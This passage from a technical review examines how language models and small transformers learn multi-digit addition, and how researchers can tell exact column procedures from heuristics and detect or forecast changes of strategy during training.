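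The leading models must therefore carry out something close to an exact procedure when they can write out their reasoning. But the whole procedure need not be in their layers. A model that recalls that 7 + 8 + 1 is 16, writes the 6 and the carry, and moves to the next column needs only a small table of facts and a way to keep its place. The facts could come from memory or from a bag of heuristics that is reliable for single digits. The scores don't distinguish these possibilities, because Mohsenvand compared only the final answers.

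#### Answers from code

A model can also write a short program to do the sum. Bie and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on long additions. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not use code or copied the result incorrectly. Accuracy with code is therefore evidence that a model can recognise a sum, write code for it and copy the answer, but not that it can add.

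Recognising when to calculate is a separate skill from calculating. When Mohsenvand gave Qwen3.5-0.8B four examples of calling an external calculator, the model called it in only 81% of the cases that needed it. Further training raised this to 99%, but the model still set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems. In FARRA, the simulation of children's fraction errors, the difficulty likewise lay in choosing a procedure rather than carrying it out.

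#### A guarantee for every length

Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, solved all 220 problems using the same small model with some added weights. A conventional program lays the numbers out on a grid and gives the model three cells at a time. From these cells alone, the model outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. Addition therefore involves only 242 different inputs, because two cells each hold a digit or a blank, with or without a carry. All the procedures together involve 2,446 inputs.

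Before the extra training, the model passed only 12 of the 2,446 views. Afterward, it gave the right output for all of them. Mohsenvand proved that getting every view right makes the model exact on numbers of any length, provided the surrounding program is correct.

He also proved that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee if each step can read the earlier ones, as in ordinary written reasoning. In his counterexample, a small disturbance grows with the amount of text but causes no errors until the text is longer than anything in the test. GPT-6.1 Sol may not have such a fault, but 217 right answers out of 220 can't rule one out. Sketchpad avoids the problem because the model learned only the single steps of column arithmetic, while the surrounding program keeps track of the position and lays out each problem.

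## Detecting a change of procedure

Mohsenvand could check every possible input to Sketchpad's model, but nobody can do that for an ordinary network. Researchers who think a network has moved from heuristics to an exact procedure have to infer its strategy before and after the change. They also have to rule out the possibility that the apparent change comes only from how they scored the network.

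The table compares what several tests should find in a learner that relies on a single kind of strategy.

| Test | Retrieval | Bag of heuristics | Exact procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sums of a practised length | Wrong | Often right or close | Right, apart from slips |
| Longer numbers | Wrong | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy declines gradually |
| Sums with carries | Harder only if less practised | Errors where the rules leave several answers open | Errors where a step goes wrong |
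| Effort | Same for all sums | Much the same for all sums | Usually grows with the number of steps |
| Swapping in a different carry | No carry to swap | No predictable change | The next digit changes by one |

### Choosing sums that separate the strategies

The sums 256 + 142 and 256 + 147 have the same hundreds and tens digits, but their answers are 398 and 403. In both, the tens digits add up to 9, so the ones column determines whether the hundreds column receives a carry. A learner that looks only one column to the right of the hundreds can't tell which sum needs that carry.

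*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested language models, including Gemma and Mistral, on groups of three-digit sums. The models usually got the hundreds digit right when looking one column ahead was enough, as in 252 + 163. They tended to fail when the tens digits added up to 9, because the carry then depends on the units digits. Only a tenth of random sums are like this, so an ordinary test would barely reveal the weakness.

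A digit that is one too low suggests a dropped carry, but the learner may instead have added the column incorrectly. To separate these cases in Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues used a probe to read the column total from the model's activity. If the total was right and the digit was off by one, they attributed the error to the carry.

Counting carries isn't a reliable way to rank sums by difficulty, since Olmo-3 did best in Dalton's tests when a carry passed through every column.

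### How accuracy should fall with length

A learner that gets each column right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting all n columns right. That chance is 94% for 6 columns, 82% for 20 and 37% for 100, so occasional slips alone can explain a smooth decline in accuracy as the number of columns grows.

Now suppose the learner practised with up to six columns, and its accuracy falls from 94% at six columns to 5% at seven. Slips could explain this only if the learner got the seventh column right just 5% or so of the time. Such a sharp drop just beyond the practised length suggests that the learner has no general procedure.

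The collapse could also come from an unfamiliar layout. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes a useful control for networks trained on two-digit sums. Researchers first test the network on two-digit numbers written with a leading zero, as in 047 + 038, and then on sums that need three digits. A network that fails on 047 + 038 has trouble with the layout, since the calculation is no harder.

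Errors at different steps may not be independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. If errors were independent and a model got each step right with probability p, its chance of having made no mistake would fall to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or 69 steps for p = 0.99. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

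The models became less accurate at each step as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. When the researchers put more mistakes into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. A steep decline in accuracy on written arithmetic is therefore weak evidence against a model using an exact procedure until researchers correct the earlier steps and check whether accuracy recovers.

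Large models' carry errors also cluster in columns where the next column to the right adds up to 9 or 10, which is true of about a fifth of columns. To test whether these errors were independent, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 such columns and counted how many the model got right before its first carry error. If the errors are independent and each column has error probability q, the chance of getting exactly i right first is q(1 − q)ⁱ. This formula fitted several models well, especially Gemma 3 27B, although some made fewer errors than expected at the last of the 15 columns.

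Accuracy can even rise with length. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its input system groups digits in threes and leaves a shorter group at the end of other numbers. The dips in accuracy at other lengths therefore probably don't show the limits of its procedure.

Effort is harder to measure in a network than in a child. A network that writes out its steps should write more of them for longer sums if it works column by column. But a transformer that answers directly could compute all the carries in parallel, so constant effort isn't evidence against an exact procedure.

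### Following one network through training

Psychologists use the microgenetic method to observe a child discovering a strategy. The method suits networks well because researchers can test every checkpoint on the same arithmetic problems without giving the network practice.

Checkpoints have to be close enough together to capture the change. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained networks on eight tasks, including addition, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps. The smallest network reached 50% accuracy on two-digit addition at step 5,700. Checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, like those in the Pythia study of heuristics, would have missed the whole change.

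Analysing each sum matters because average accuracy can stay the same when a network changes strategy. Suppose half the test sums need a carry. At first the network uses heuristics that get 70% of each kind right. It then moves to a column procedure that often drops the carry, so it gets every sum without a carry right but only 40% of the others, which still averages 70%.

| Share of sums solved in columns | Correct without a carry | Correct with a carry | Correct overall |
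|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The overall score stays at 70% while the strategy changes completely. Someone who looked only at sums with carries would conclude that the network was getting worse, although it had learned most of a better procedure.

Averaging over networks can mislead in the same way. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on tasks that included length generalization, networks trained from different random starting points could split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. If nine networks score 0% and one scores 100%, their average is 10%, even though no network scored near 10%.

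### Fitting a mixture of strategies

*Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* used a statistical model to track the changing shares of several strategies in children. Researchers can do something similar with a network's checkpoints by writing each candidate strategy as a program, calculating the probability it would give to each answer, and finding the mixture of strategies that best matches the network at each checkpoint.

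*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared four strategies with networks trained to predict the next state in a sequence. Two of the strategies counted how often each state had appeared, and the other two counted which states had followed which. In each pair, one strategy predicted directly from the counts, while the other used them to find the closest match among the training tasks. A weighted average of the four strategies' predictions matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly throughout training.

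Another test of the networks didn't depend on the fitted weights. Shuffling a sequence keeps the frequency of each state but destroys the information about which state follows which. If a network's predictions change a lot after shuffling, it must have been using the order.

Gibson and colleagues saw the training loss pause near the values expected from particular strategies in a similar task. With only two candidates, the calculation is simpler. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far a network's predictions were from those of a general strategy, G, and a memorising one, M:

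position = ½ × [1 + (distance to G − distance to M) / distance between G and M]

A position of 0 matches the general strategy (G) and 1 matches the memorising strategy (M). If G and M are 10 units apart and the network is 2 units from G and 8 from M, its position is 0.2.

For addition, the candidates could include retrieval, the two partial rules and column addition. The test sums must be chosen so that the answers distinguish between them. Suppose a network answers 256 + 147 with 403 in 70% of cases and 303 in 30%. It might use column addition 70% of the time and a rule that never carries into the hundreds 30% of the time. But it would give the same split if it used column addition 40% of the time and, in the other 60%, looked only at the tens digits, whose sum of 9 doesn't settle whether to carry into the hundreds, and guessed with even odds.

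The sum 252 + 163 distinguishes the two mixtures. The first would still give a wrong answer, 315, in 30% of cases, while the second would always give 415, because looking one column ahead is enough for this sum.

A good fit still describes only the network's outputs, and two different methods can give identical answers, as Zhong and colleagues found with the clock and pizza algorithms. If researchers leave the network's real strategy off the list of candidates, the fit will divide its share among the others.

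### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues knew that their finished network added numbers by rotation on five circles, and they used this to follow the procedure through training. At each earlier checkpoint, they divided the network's scores into the part that followed those five circles and the rest.

- Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five-circle part remains. It falls as the rotation method develops.
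- Excluded loss is its error on the training sums without the five-circle part. It rises as the network comes to depend on rotation for sums it had memorised.

These measures revealed three phases.

| Phase | Passes through the training data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
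| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network spent about 8,000 passes building the rotation method before its accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The jump came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Dating the change of procedure by the jump in accuracy would put it thousands of passes too late.

Researchers could calculate these measures only after training, when they knew which circles to look for. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes progress measures in general as relying on this kind of hindsight. The split also could not have revealed another general method that the network used briefly, because that method's contribution would have counted as part of "everything else", along with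 the memorised answers.

Sometimes the pattern to look for is known from the task, so there is no need to work out a finished network's method first. For example, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applied the split to a task whose correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that need no analysis of the task. They are harder to interpret, which matters here because a general sign of progress doesn't show which procedure the network is learning.

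Researchers also need to keep measuring networks after they generalise, because differences can emerge later. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured how many dimensions two networks effectively used to represent numbers. When the networks generalised, they used about 46 and 48. After much longer training, one still used about 42, while the other used about 12.

### Progress that accuracy can't reveal

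Barak and colleagues, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), studied sparse parity, a task in which partial knowledge is useless. A network is given a row of zeros and ones and has to determine whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is odd. If the secret positions are 2, 5 and 9, a network that has found only positions 2 and 5 can do no better than chance, because the digit at position 9 is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

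Its accuracy therefore stays at 50% until it has also found position 9. Barak and colleagues showed that training can make steady progress during this time without visibly changing loss or accuracy. For most of addition, however, heuristics can narrow down the answer. The ones digit is an exception, because neither input digit predicts it alone.

#### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

The choice of score can make gradual progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent leaps in the abilities of larger models come from scores that give no credit for partly correct answers. If errors are independent, a model that gets 80% of digits right will get about 11% of ten-digit answers completely right. At 90% per digit, it will get about 35% right, and at 99%, about 90%.

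Quanta Magazine reports that researchers found a gradual increase in correct digits on addition problems as models got larger, but that other scientists did not think this fully dispelled the idea that new abilities appear suddenly.

There is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the test loss also fell suddenly, even though loss improves with any rise in the probability of the right answer. Zhao, Qin and colleagues also found that their results held with continuous measures of loss.

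A smoother score can improve well before a network can do the task. In Billa's networks, the probability of the right answer made half of its improvement 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. When the probability reached that halfway mark, the networks typically got only 0–15% of answers right.

The shape of a learning curve, whether smooth or sudden, is weak evidence of whether a network has changed its procedure. A network could use column addition throughout, and its score for complete answers would still jump as it made fewer errors. It could also move gradually from heuristics to column addition without any jump in its score.

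### The local learning coefficient

Some researchers look for changes in the complexity of a network's solution, which they can estimate without knowing the procedure. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep its loss low. The volume of nearby settings that raise the loss by less than a small amount ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

Take a network with two weights, x and y, whose loss rises by x² + y² as they move away from zero. The settings that raise the loss by less than ε fill a disc with area πε. Dividing ε by 100 divides this area by 100, so λ is 1. If y has no effect and the loss rises by only x², these settings form a strip of width 2√ε. Dividing ε by 100 then divides the area by only 10, so λ is ½. The second solution is simpler because one of its weights can take any value.

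Real networks have too many weights for this calculation. Researchers instead estimate λ by taking a random walk through weight settings close to the current one and measuring how much the loss rises on average. A larger rise gives a higher estimate.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ while training a language model with about 3 million weights. They marked a boundary between stages each time λ levelled off, which gave five stages. Most of the boundaries matched changes in what the model did. It learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage, learned common longer phrases in the second, and built a circuit for repeating patterns from earlier in the text in the third and fourth.

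The estimates are less reliable for larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) obtained values in the hundreds for Pythia models with millions to billions of weights and regards these values as unrealistic. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard sampling method can produce plausible but wrong values without any obvious sign of failure. A change in λ during one training run is probably more informative than the exact value of λ.

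λ also doesn't seem to give advance warning. Billa found no distinct change in it before networks learned a task. According to Billa, Cullen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about grokking in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026). λ measures only complexity, so it can't distinguish a new procedure from a larger collection of heuristics that is equally complex.

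### Can researchers predict a transition?

An early-warning signal has to appear before a transition, and only when one is coming. Some popular candidates appear too late. *ILDR* (2026) notes that the overall size of a network's weights usually changes at or after the moment of grokking.

Billa's preferred signal is RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions a network's activity effectively uses. If activity is spread equally over four directions, RankMe is 4. In every network, RankMe collapsed early in training and then recovered. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the collapse always came before the network learned the task.

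This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an event that always happens at the start of training will precede anything a network learns later. The collapse came within the first 1,000 steps for every task, while the networks needed 2,600 to 5,700 steps to learn two-digit addition. Billa acknowledges that RankMe did not predict the order in which networks learned the hard tasks.

Billa also reports the pattern in Pythia-2.8B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The collapse happened at step 32, about 49,000 steps before the model succeeded at logical deduction, so it would have been little help in predicting when the model would succeed.

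Probes gave a more direct hint of hidden progress. Just before the smallest network reached 50% accuracy on two-digit addition, a probe could predict 75% of the tokens in its answers, while the network got 43% of whole answers right. These figures are closer than they look because, if errors are independent, 75% accuracy per digit makes 56% of two-digit answers and 42% of three-digit answers entirely correct. The gap was larger in some of the bigger networks, so these networks may have contained information that they weren't yet using.

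#### Forecasts with false alarms counted

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) set a stricter test by training 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points and predicting when each would learn induction. A network that has learned induction can find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Howe's warning sign was an attention head that attends to the previous token. Such heads are known to form part of the induction circuit.

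The networks learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps before a network learned it, and the order of the warnings almost perfectly matched the order in which the networks learned. A rule based on training loss predicted that order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

To count false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on data without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the circuit. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then froze the forecasting rule and applied it to 20 new networks with changed settings, and 19 learned induction within the predicted range.

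The rule failed in further tests. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction, and the rule gave false warnings in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Requiring a small improvement in copying at the same checkpoint removed these false warnings. Changing the learning rate also changed the time between the warning and induction, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with a ratio. On average, a network learned induction at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, so a warning at step 5,000 would predict induction at about step 5,950. The revised rule worked on all five networks in a new test.

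The same early sign appeared before induction in public checkpoints of Pythia and two generations of OLMo, which extends the finding beyond invented languages. But these models can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because each setting has only one run and all the Pythia models changed at about the same point.

This is the best evidence so far that researchers can predict a transition inside a network, but it covers one ability with a known early sign. Howe's attempt to forecast grokking on algorithmic tasks failed. Networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before they generalised. Nobody has yet identified an equally reliable early sign of column addition. An attention head that matches digits in the same column is a natural candidate, but a network could also use one for heuristics.

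### A protocol for testing a claimed transition

Suppose researchers suspect that a network has moved from heuristics to column addition. They could test the claim in five steps.

1. Before training, define the transition and write the rival strategies as programs. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98% accuracy on unseen problems at three evaluations in a row, which prevents a brief spike from counting. The test should include longer numbers, familiar numbers in a longer layout, and pairs such as 256 + 142 and 256 + 147. If a rival strategy predicts the network's later answers as well as column addition does, the tests don't support the claim.

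2. Train several networks from different random starting points, and some on sums that never need a carry. Save frequent checkpoints until well after the suspected change. Any internal signal that also appears in the networks without carries is not evidence that a network has learned to carry.

3. At each checkpoint, fit a mixture of the strategies to half the test sums and use it to predict the answers to the other half, including the wrong ones. If accuracy rises but the mixture stays the same, the network has become more reliable at its old strategies.

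4. Patch a carry from one sum into another whose column total is the same, at checkpoints before and after the suspected change. Afterwards, the next digit should change by one, and digits further left should change only if the carry passes through them. If the swap works equally well before the change, the network was already carrying. If it never works, the researchers may have looked in the wrong place, as Dalton may have done with Olmo-3. They should try the same method on a network trained to produce explicit carries before treating the failure as evidence.

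5. Ablate the neurons that match the old heuristics at the same checkpoints. If this harms accuracy as much after the change as before, the network hasn't discarded those heuristics, although it may now use them as steps in a procedure. The carry swap can help distinguish these cases.

The strongest evidence against a transition would be a jump in accuracy on complete answers with no other change. Accuracy would still collapse just beyond the practised length, the mixture of strategies would stay the same, and swapping carries would have no effect, even though it does have an effect in the comparison network.
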